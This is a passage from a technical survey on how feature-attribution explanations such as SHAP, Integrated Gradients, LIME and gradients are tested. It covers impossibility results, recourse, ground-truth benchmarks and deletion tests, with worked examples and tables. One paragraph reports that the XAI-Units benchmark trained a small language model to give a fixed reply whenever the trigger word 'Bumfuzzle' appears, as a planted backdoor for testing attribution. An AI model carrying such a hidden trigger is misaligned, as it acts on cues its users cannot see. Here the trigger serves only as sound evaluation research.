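Some later papers misreport this result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, cite it as a proof that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove in an appendix and Sarpong and Commey report in their list of each method's properties. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem assumes that a method has both properties and limits what a user can infer from its scores. Caraker and colleagues' own theorem does rule out a combination of properties, but it concerns rankings of collinear features across retrained models.

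The theorem does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which are not complete. It also does not cover conditional SHAP, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result but would need a different proof. Binary features are excluded too, because the theorem requires features that can take more than a few values.

This last limit affects one of the paper's own examples, in which Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values, the scores that SHAP computes, to study the eligibility criteria of cancer trials. They took a value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death between treatments. If each criterion is either used or dropped, the theorem does not strictly apply, but the inference can still fail. Suppose that adding a criterion raises the hazard ratio by 0.1 when a second criterion is absent and lowers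 it by 0.1 when the second is present. The Shapley value averages the two effects to zero, although dropping the criterion would change the hazard ratio in either case.

### A negative score for a feature that raises the output

The scores can mislead even for a very simple model. One example is f = x² − x at x = 1, with a baseline distributed uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5. The output at this point is 0. Over the baseline, x² averages 1.5²/3 = 0.75 and x averages 0, so the average output is 0.75. Any complete method therefore gives the feature a score of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

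This negative score is correct as a comparison with the baseline, since the output at x = 1 is below average, but an applicant can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower the feature. The slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, even though the score is negative.

### Simple models and small changes

Attributions do support reliable inferences when the user knows that the model is simple. If f is linear with weights wⱼ, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give

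φⱼ = wⱼ · (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

where x′ⱼ is the feature's average value on the baseline. Dividing the score by the distance xⱼ − x′ⱼ recovers the weight, which is the slope everywhere. The division fails only if the feature sits exactly at its baseline average. Skipping it can reverse the answer when the feature is below its baseline, as in the earlier example of body mass index.

For nonlinear models, a user can answer questions about sufficiently small changes with the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know whether moving a feature by up to δ changes the output by more than δε or by no more than half that amount. They prove that a rule based on the gradient achieves specificity and sensitivity of 1 if δ is small enough. Methods that are both complete and linear are no better than guessing at this task, however small δ is, because their scores still depend on the output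 at a distant baseline.

However, how small δ must be depends on the model. The models f = 0 and f = 1000x² both have a slope of zero at x = 0, but the second reaches 0.1 by x = 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues state their result for a class of differentiable models at once, but in their proof δ depends on the particular model. A user who wants to fix δ in advance therefore needs a limit on how fast the slope can change.

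If the slope changes by at most β per unit of the feature, the output after a change of size δ differs from the gradient's prediction by at most βδ²/2. A user could then rely on the gradient for the direction of the output's change whenever the feature changes by less than 2 · |slope| / β. For x² − x, the slope is 1 at x = 1 and changes by 2 per unit, so the gradient gives the right direction for every change smaller than 1. This bound is exact, since lowering x by 1 leaves the output unchanged at 0.

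Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, generalise the role of simplicity. In their setup, a user knows what class of models f belongs to and what f predicts at x, and then learns an explanation such as an attribution. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, it has a positive probability of ruling out at least one combination of outputs that the possible models could produce on that sample. The table gives their main results for attributions, which concern tabular data.

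| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable models, even if the slope has a fixed upper limit; all polynomials | models with limits on both the slope and how fast it changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | decision trees up to a fixed depth |

The negative result for the gradient holds because adding a tiny wiggle to a straight line can give it any slope at x while barely changing its outputs elsewhere. If the user cannot rule out such wiggles, she cannot use the slope at x to draw firm conclusions about the model's behavior at any other input.

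SHAP scores also depend on the model's behavior away from x, through its average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. But a random sample of continuous data almost never contains such a point, so a deep enough tree can produce any outputs on the sample and still receive the same SHAP scores. This happens even for sums of one-feature trees, which have no interactions and which researchers usually consider the ideal case for SHAP. Günther and colleagues also prove that collecting attributions for any finite number of inputs does not help.

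These results set a standard that is extreme in both directions. An attribution counts as informative if it excludes even one obscure possibility with certainty, and as uninformative otherwise. A user who thinks wild models unlikely might still learn something from an uninformative attribution, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. The proof for trees of depth K uses a sample large enough to fill all 2^K leaves, and a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They advise supplying information about the model's complexity along with the attribution. For instance, a lender could report a limit on how fast the slope changes near the applicant, which would let the applicant apply the calculation above.

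### Asking the model directly

A user who can run the model can test its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the simplest such test, which tries many nearby inputs. They assume that the output changes by at most L when every feature changes by at most one unit, and take the model's original output as zero. The user runs the model on n random inputs in which the p features of interest have increased by up to δ, and concludes that these features matter if any output is above zero.

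The specificity of this test is 1, because a model that ignores the features never produces a change. To find the sensitivity, suppose that the output reaches ε at some point. It must then be above zero everywhere within a distance of ε/L of that point, and a random input lands in this region with probability (2ε/(Lδ))^p. The sensitivity is therefore

1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^p)^n

In the paper's example, each of a watermark's ten pixels may change by 5%, the model has L = 1, and the user wants to detect a change of more than 1% in the output. For a single pixel, 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five queries already give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten pixels, the chance that one query lands in the right region falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, and a sensitivity of 90% takes about 22,000 queries (Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000). For twenty pixels, the same sensitivity would take about 210 million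 queries.

The formula also applies only when the region lies well inside the range being tested. If the output changes only when all ten pixels are near their upper limit, the region is half as wide along each of them, and the user needs about 22 million random queries instead of 22,000.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing queries does much better in the worst case. Methods such as RISE need far fewer queries, but nobody has proved which questions they answer reliably. Users can often save more queries by narrowing the question. For example, checking whether the prediction changes when a particular clean patch replaces the watermark takes one extra query.

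### Is the worst case typical?

The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not how often training produces them. If training rarely produces anything like models A and B above, SHAP could still work well in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with an average-case result and experiments.

The average-case result uses models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, and for baselines similar to the one in the example, the attribution and the slope have different signs for between 25% and 50% of models. With n = 2 and the baseline from −1.5 to 1.5, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.25a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. The attribution is negative for practically every model in this family, so its sign is right about as often as a user would be by always answering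 that raising the feature lowers the output.

This result concerns only the sign of the score, though. A user who knows that the model has the form ax² − x can work out the full answer from the score's value, using a = 4(φ + 1). The score of −0.75 gives a = 1 and hence a slope of +1, which is correct. The attribution fails in this family because of how the user reads it, whereas in the main theorem no way of reading the attribution could give the right answer.

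The researchers trained ten neural networks with different random seeds on each of five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). They explained 20 test examples with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME.

To find the correct answers, the researchers made 20 copies of each example, varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the model on the copies. For recourse, they checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up or when it went down. In the spurious-feature task, they counted a feature as important if the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. They took an attribution score above some threshold to mean that raising the feature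 would raise the output, and a score with a large enough absolute value to mean that the feature was important. They tried 40 thresholds and compared the rates of true and false positives.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular tasks but not on others. On images, all the methods were close to chance. Results were similar when the features varied by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for the slope at one point to describe their behaviour nearby.

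These networks were trained in the ordinary way on real data, so the failures do not depend on specially constructed models. But the decision rule is partly responsible for the poor result on recourse, because it treats a contribution as if it were a slope. As shown above, this can give the wrong direction even in a linear model when the feature is below its baseline. The tabular features were centred at zero, which put many values below the baselines of both SHAP (the average) and Integrated Gradients (zero). SHAP would have done badly on this test even with linear models, where dividing a feature's contribution by its signed distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, possibly because no value in the data is then below it.

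Bilodeau and colleagues took the rule from published uses of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so it reflects practice. Their experiments are therefore good evidence against a common way of reading these scores, but weaker evidence that the scores contain nothing useful. The image results are narrower still, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested ten pixels per image, while people usually look at heat maps to find important regions.

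### Why no method wins everywhere

The local methods also have limits, which Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace to the inputs that each method examines. They show that eight common methods all do the same thing in different ways: they approximate the model f around x with a simple model g, usually a linear one, whose weights are the attribution. In symbols, each method chooses g to minimise

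E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

where ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ measures how badly g matches f after that change. The distribution of ξ defines the method's neighbourhood. Some methods match the outputs of f and others match its slopes. Grad-CAM does not fit the scheme.

The table groups the eight methods by neighbourhood. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to the features instead of switching them on and off.

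| Neighbourhood | Methods | Scores for a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| x plus random noise | gradient (with vanishing noise), SmoothGrad, C-LIME | weights |
| x scaled towards zero | gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | weights times input |
| x with some features set to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | weights times input |

Han and colleagues then prove a theorem they call "no free lunch". Let D be the worst error, over all possible inputs, of the best simple model. However well an explanation matches f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least D. For f = x² − x at x = 1, the gradient gives the line x − 1. At x = 1.1 this line predicts 0.1, close to the true output of 0.11, but at x = −1.5 it predicts −2.5 when the output is 3.75. If f is linear, D is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

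The theorem alone is a mild warning, since the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody asks about. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues is more worrying for the methods it covers, because their scores can be misleading even in the neighbourhood the user chose. The function-approximation view is mainly useful for connecting a question to a method. Once the user specifies which input changes matter to her and how to measure error, the definition determines the best linear explanation.

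The same choice determines which methods do best in a test. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of countries, using World Health Organization data, and explained 100 predictions. They then changed the features that each method had ranked lowest, which should change the output only slightly if the method is good. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They found the same pattern on a dataset of home-equity loan applicants. These results in trained networks agree with Yeh and colleagues' result on infidelity, that the perturbation largely determines which method is best.

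Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that recovers the model exactly whenever the model is as simple as the explanation. For continuous features this favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, and for on-off features it favours LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. One of their arguments is that setting a continuous feature to zero can miss its effect. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so changing x from 1 to 0 leaves the output the same, although the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1. But their criterion counts weights as the correct answer and weights times input as a failure, so a loan officer who needs contributions would choose the wrong method by following the recommendation.

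### Recourse without sudden jumps

An applicant who wants advice may also expect people with nearly identical applications to receive nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can always meet both demands. They call a method recourse sensitive if moving the input in the direction given by its scores leads to a good enough outcome whenever the user can reach one. They call it robust if the scores change continuously with the input. Under mild conditions on what the user wants, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

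Their example is f = x². Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. If x is above 0.75, only moving up achieves this, so the score must be positive. If x is below −0.75, only moving down does, so the score must be negative. A score that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero gives no direction, even though the user could succeed by moving either way at every point between −0.75 and 0.75. SmoothGrad, for instance, gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

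Fokkema and colleagues also show such a failure with a model that accepts a profile photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photograph, LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based methods each gave every pixel the same score. A user following those scores would brighten or darken the whole picture evenly, or leave it alone, and none of these changes the contrast. Darkening only the background would have got the photograph accepted.

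This conflict affects every attribution method, complete or not, but only for some models and near the inputs where the best direction switches. It disappears in classification if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the region. The nearest accepted input is then always unique, and the direction towards it changes continuously. Linear classifiers have a convex accepted region, but most useful models are not so simple. Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should come first when the two demands conflict. They also suggest giving users every direction that works. In the example, a user at x = 0 would learn that she can move either up or down, and a user at x = 1 would learn that she has to move up.

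## Where can a correct attribution to compare with come from?

The most direct way to test an attribution is to compare it with a ground truth, meaning a known correct attribution for the same model and input. Some researchers take the ground truth from the process that generated the labels, and others take it from the model. These two ground truths can differ because a model may not use the features that determined the labels.

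### What determined the labels and what the model used

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) argues that a model may not follow the ground truth of its training data when other features are correlated with the ones that determine the labels. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is strongly correlated with C, and B with D. A model can then be very accurate while using only C and D. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to C and D, but a benchmark that treats A and B as the correct answer would mark it wrong, and would give full marks to an attribution that credits A and B, which the model doesn't use.

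Accurate models do learn such shortcuts. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and near the edge. The network classified every training image correctly, but it used only the objects near the edge.

Faber and colleagues wrote about graph neural networks, which make predictions about structures of nodes and links. A common test for these networks plants a house-shaped pattern in a larger graph and treats the whole house as the correct explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) points out that the square and triangle within the house also lead to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, so a network may need only part of the house. A network may even use none of a planted pattern, according to a summary of Faber and colleagues' findings in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*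 (2023). If it has to distinguish pattern A from pattern B, it can check only for B and answer A by default, and no faithful attribution could then find pattern A.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this difficulty the blame problem, which arises when an attribution differs from the ground truth and nobody can tell whether the attribution method made a mistake or the model learned something unexpected. Making the features independent, as OpenXAI's data generator does, keeps the model from using one feature as a substitute for another, but the comparison still requires an accurate model.

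### Should an attribution credit a suppressor?

An accurate model may also need a suppressor, like the patient's age in the earlier blood-pressure example. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built a benchmark around such features. In their example, the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. To put numbers on it, let y be the disease signal, code sex as x₂ = ½ or −½, and let the marker reading be

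x₁ = y + 2x₂

The model f = x₁ − 2x₂ subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the marker and recovers y exactly. Sex is independent of y, yet its coefficient is twice as large in magnitude as the marker's.

A patient with y = 1 and x₂ = −½ has an average marker reading of 0, because the patient's low normal level offsets the raised signal. Relative to the average patient, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give (0, 1), attributing the whole diagnosis to sex. If the sexes are equally common and y is distributed symmetrically around zero, conditional SHAP gives (½, ½).

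Wilming and colleagues consider such credit misleading and propose counting a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label. To test attribution methods against this criterion, they trained linear classifiers on synthetic images with informative pixels and suppressor pixels. Most of the methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, did not distinguish the two kinds of pixel. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for a problem with two features and finds that several methods credit the suppressor whenever the features are correlated.

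The covariance of each feature with the model's output is one measure that passes. In the example, the output equals y, which is independent of sex, so sex scores zero. But this measure describes the whole dataset instead of one patient.

The argument for crediting suppressors is that the model depends on them. If the marker reading stays at 0 and x₂ changes from −½ to ½, the output falls from 1 to −1. An auditor who saw a score of zero would miss this. Sex is also informative once the marker reading is known, since among patients with a reading of 0 it separates those with a raised signal from those with a lowered one. The proposed criterion also depends on facts outside the model. If the disease were more common in one sex, sex would be associated with the label, but the gradient of the same model would still be (1, −2). A method given only the model and the input cannot distinguish the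 two situations.

The dispute is therefore about what an attribution should show. A doctor who wants to know whether sex is linked to the disease needs a method that gives suppressors no credit. An auditor checking whether the model's output depends on sex needs a method that does credit them, so crediting the suppressor is correct when the goal is faithfulness. Haufe and colleagues add that advice based on the model is also limited, because changing a suppressor may change the prediction without changing the real outcome.

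### What each source guarantees

Researchers have used six main sources of ground truth, and each guarantees something different.

| Source | What it establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | which features people find relevant | the model may use others |
| Synthetic data | which features determined the label | the model may use a substitute or a suppressor |
| Transparent model | the exact formula of the model | results may not carry over to complex models |
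| Hand-built network | every step of the computation | the network may be unlike trained ones |
| Altered dataset | that an accurate model uses a planted feature | other features may still affect single outputs |
| Controlled intervention | how the output responds to one chosen change | it gives no scores for the other features |

As explained earlier, human annotation measures plausibility. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that researchers proposed SmoothGrad partly because its pictures look cleaner than the gradient's, although nobody has shown that a correct picture should be smooth.

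A controlled intervention, such as comparing a model's outputs on the same X-rays with and without a watermark, works well when the user already suspects a particular feature. But Zhou and colleagues point out that people often use attributions to discover problems they have not thought of. The altered image may also be out of distribution.

Researchers can read the correct attribution from the formula of a transparent model. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, generated 2,000 random formulas, each a sum of terms, and took the value of each term as its true contribution. SHAP came closest to these values. All the methods did worse as the number of features and interactions grew. LIME explained only 39% of the formulas, so its average covers an easier set of formulas.

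They also trained additive models on house prices, the COMPAS data and home-equity loans. SHAP's error, measured as cosine distance (0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for perpendicular ones), was at most 0.003. LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

SHAP succeeds partly because of the choice of ground truth. If every term contains only one feature, exact SHAP scores equal the terms minus their averages, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the averages back before comparing. If a term contains several features, they check only the total. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the correct total is 1, so both (½, ½) and (1, 0) would pass. The test therefore does not settle how a method should divide credit within an interaction.

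### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

To get a ground truth for ordinary trained networks on realistic data, Zhou and colleagues modify the dataset. They first weaken the link between the original features and the labels by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. A binary classifier that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. Next, they alter the inputs according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every positive image. A model whose expected accuracy exceeds the limit must be using the alteration. At r = 0.5, the original features don't help predict the new labels, so a nearly perfect model must get its accuracy from the alteration.

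This avoids a fault in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background matched the label perfectly and researchers treated the background as the only correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on that dataset could be accurate using the background alone, the animal alone or both.

They score an attribution by the share of credit it gives to the region R where an alteration could appear:

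share = Σ_{i in R} |φᵢ| / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

The region where the alteration would appear is part of the correct attribution even in images without it, because a model can use the alteration's absence. If only positive images have a watermark in the top corner, an empty corner is evidence for a negative label.

The image experiments used photographs of similar bird species and five kinds of alteration: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise and a watermark. Of the 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy on test images, and the researchers explained these with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. No method consistently gave the region nearly all the credit. SHAP did best, giving the region 69% of the credit on average when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for random scores. Several methods found the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, so they could mislead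 people about the reason for a negative prediction.

As training made a network more accurate, it had to rely more on the alteration, but only SHAP on watermarks showed a clear and consistent rise in the share. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, which limits its use for finding hidden flaws, since faint artifacts are the ones people are most likely to miss without help.

However, a share below 1 can still be correct. High accuracy guarantees that the network's correct answers depend on the planted feature, but other pixels could still lower a probability from 0.99 to 0.95 without changing the answer. A faithful attribution would give those pixels some credit. Zhou and colleagues reply that users mainly need to learn where the accuracy comes from. That is reasonable for someone looking for artifacts, and a method fails at this task if its share is close to that of random scores.

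The researchers also gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Over 11 training runs, the articles received 10.3% of the attention on average, compared with their 7.9% share of the text. One likely reason is that the network mixed information from neighbouring words before it applied attention, so attention to another word could still draw on an article.

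Models that select a few words and predict from those alone did better, and usually selected almost only articles. But when the articles in half of each review were unrelated to the label, one type of model often selected some of those unrelated articles too. A reader would wrongly conclude that those articles influenced the prediction.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that before any real audit, developers plant a known artifact in the data, train a model that has to use it, and check whether the chosen attribution method finds it.

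### Networks built by hand

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. In their main environment, AttributionLab, each image contains patches of several colours on a uniform background. The network counts the pixels of each colour and predicts the most common one. Every patch pixel matters equally, counting for the prediction if it has the predicted colour and against it otherwise. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, comparable to a small image classifier.

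The researchers compared attributions with the true map using the F₁ score, which is high only if a method credits most of the relevant pixels and few others. They set the pass mark at 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | passed when signs were ignored, failed on positive and negative pixels separately |
| LIME | passed or failed depending on how software divided the image into segments |
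| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | passed with the true background colour as baseline, failed with black |
| Grad-CAM | passed for positive pixels against a blurred map |

DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. Integrated Gradients and occlusion failed because their baseline was black, a common default, instead of the true background, a very slightly lighter grey (20, 20, 20 on a scale from 0 to 255). A user could not correct this on a real photograph, where nobody knows the true baseline.

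A failure here disproves the claim that a method with those settings works for every network of this kind. Passing proves much less, since the method may fail on another network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully resemble a trained network.

Knowing the correct attribution also lets researchers check other tests. One version of the network reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do with out-of-distribution inputs. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by agreement with the true map and by insertion, a test that adds pixels in order of their scores and measures the output. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.42 for the predictable network and 0.02 for the unpredictable one. For deletion, which removes pixels instead, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

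*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to one model behaviour at a time, much as programmers test individual functions of a program. Most of its tests on tabular data pair a hand-built network with a correct attribution. The table shows the mean squared error of five methods. Shapley sampling estimates SHAP scores by adding features in random orders. The test in the last row has no correct attribution, so that row instead shows the largest change in the attribution after a tiny change in the input.

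| Behaviour | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| Cancellation | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| Zero value that matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
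| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |
| Discontinuous slope | 1.896 | 1.896 | 0.825 | 2.089 | 1.972 |

Gradient × input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, so it gives a heart rate of zero a score of zero, even though that value matters a great deal to a diagnosis. The gradient-based methods also fail the cancellation test, in which one feature switches off the effect of another, as when a fever drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. The gradients in the network are then zero, so these methods give both features a score of zero.

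SHAP's errors on interactions and cancellations depend on how Lee and colleagues define the correct answer. Suppose that salary adds 1 to a young applicant's credit score and 3 to an older applicant's. If the baseline is a young applicant with no salary, the benchmark changes the age first and then adds the salary, so for an older applicant it counts 3 for salary and 0 for age as correct. Exact SHAP averages over both orders and gives 2 for salary and 1 for age.

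For cancellations, the benchmark uses the opposite order, adding the ordinary feature before the one that cancels it. If the ordinary feature adds 1 and the other removes it, the correct answer is (1, −1), while exact SHAP gives (½, −½). SHAP therefore cannot get a perfect score on either test, even when it is computed exactly.

KernelSHAP's larger errors have another cause, probably too small a sample of feature sets. KernelSHAP estimates the same scores as Shapley sampling, so the two should agree when they use the same baseline. Its regression gives exact SHAP scores for any model if it includes every set of features. Too small a sample is therefore a more likely explanation than the one Lee and colleagues suggest, which is that methods based on linear regression struggle with nonlinear models.

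The tests also exposed a fault in the widely used Captum library. Its version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a baseline, applied a normalisation step at the wrong stage. This led to an error of 62.9 on a model where some features could not affect the prediction. Following the original paper's recommendation reduced the error to zero.

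Lee and colleagues repeated the tabular tests on trained networks, where errors were usually higher than on the hand-built ones. But on cancellations, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, so hand-built networks can exaggerate the weaknesses they reveal. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients are exactly zero.

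For text, they trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". On a score that rises with the credit given to this trigger, removing one word at a time scored 0.08, Shapley sampling 0.06 and Integrated Gradients −0.01. On a version trained more aggressively, the scores were 1.00, 0.67 and 0.04, even though both versions always gave the fixed reply to the trigger. The more aggressive training also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50% to 8%, which makes that version less typical of real language models.

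### Slopes or contributions as the correct answer

Even when researchers know a model's formula exactly, they have to decide which quantity to call the correct attribution. Krishna and colleagues designed agreement scores to compare two methods, but the scores can also compare an attribution with a ground truth. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two attributions have in common. Rank agreement also requires those features to have the same rank, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both.

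Rank correlation here compares the order of all n features. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i and there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

In the linear example from the first section, the slopes are (2, 1) and the contributions are (2, 5). The table shows each vector's score against the model's coefficients, then against the contributions.

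| Score | Slopes vs coefficients | Contributions vs coefficients | Slopes vs contributions | Contributions vs contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

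The gradient scores higher if the coefficients are the ground truth, and SHAP scores higher if the contributions are. Each method's output is computed correctly and is the same in both comparisons. The scores that equal 1 everywhere are uninformative here, because the top two features always match when there are only two, and all the signs are positive.

For logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues use the model's coefficients as the ground truth. Akhavan Rahnama objects that this gives every input the same correct attribution, although an explanation of one prediction should reflect that input's values. He prefers to multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, which gives the feature's contribution to the log-odds. Carmichael and Scheirer also warn against using slopes to judge contributions, because a feature's slope and its contribution can have opposite signs.

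These are good reasons to use contributions when the user wants to know what made up a score. But if the user wants to know the effect of one more unit, the correct attributions in a linear model are identical for every applicant. Multiplying by the feature's value also assumes a baseline of zero. In the linear example, measuring from (0, 6) instead changes the contributions from (2, 5) to (2, −1), which ranks x₁ first again.

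Akhavan Rahnama argues that transparent models are the only source in his survey that avoids the blame problem, because the ground truth comes from the model under test. He is right that this rules out the model as the cause of a low score, and the same is true of hand-built networks. But a method can still score low because it is meant to measure something different from what the benchmark tests.

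Which method scores best can also depend on the measure of similarity. Suppose the correct attribution is (4, 3, 1), and two methods return (8, 6, 2) and (3, 4, 1). The attribution (8, 6, 2) has the right order and proportions, so it scores higher on rank correlation and on cosine similarity, which ignores overall size. The attribution (3, 4, 1) puts the wrong feature first but is much closer in Euclidean distance, at 1.4 against 5.1. Akhavan Rahnama makes the same general point, although all three measures favour the same attribution in his numerical example. Carmichael and Scheirer found a real case in which LIME and another method, MAPLE, swapped places when the measure changed from cosine to Euclidean distance.

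For tabular data, Akhavan Rahnama suggests rank correlation, because software usually shows users a list sorted by importance. This suits a lender who has to name the main reasons for a refusal, but not someone who needs to know how much each reason mattered, since attributions of (100, 1) and (51, 50) have the same order.

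## How are attributions tested when no correct answer is known?

The correct attribution is unknown for most trained networks, so researchers usually use a removal test, which alters the features that an attribution ranks high or low and measures how the model responds. If the high-ranked features matter, altering them should change the output more than altering the others.

### Deletion, insertion and prediction gaps

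A deletion test replaces features with a baseline value such as grey or zero, a few at a time from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the model's output for the class it originally predicted after each step. The outputs form a curve, and a smaller area under it is better because the output should fall quickly when the most important features are replaced first. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area is better. Some researchers also delete the lowest-ranked features first, and then the output should stay high for as long as possible. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, described earlier, check one set of features instead of a whole curve.

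OpenXAI adds random noise to features instead of deleting them. Its two tests are the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant features (PGU), which Shanklin and colleagues write in the same notation as deletion and insertion. In simpler symbols,

PGI = E|f(x) − f(x with noise in the top k features)|

PGU = E|f(x) − f(x with noise in the other features)|

where E is the average over the noise. A good attribution has a high PGI and a low PGU.

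The table shows the results of these tests on the earlier linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5). One attribution ranks x₁ first, matching the order of the slopes (2, 1), and the other ranks x₂ first, matching the order of the contributions (2, 5). Deletion and insertion use a baseline of zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Top feature | Outputs during deletion | Outputs during insertion | PGI, k = 1 | PGU, k = 1 |
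|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (slopes) | 7, 5, 0 | 0, 2, 7 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| x₂ (contributions) | 7, 2, 0 | 0, 5, 7 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Deletion and insertion favour the contributions, because x₂ supplies 5 of the 7 units of output. PGI and PGU favour the slopes, because the same noise changes the output twice as much when added to x₁ as when added to x₂. All four results are computed correctly, but a loan officer who needs contributions should not choose a method by its PGI.

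### Out-of-distribution inputs

Removal tests depend on the assumption that the output changes because the model has lost a feature it needs. But a photograph with thousands of pixels replaced by grey is unlike the training data, and a network may misclassify it for that reason alone.

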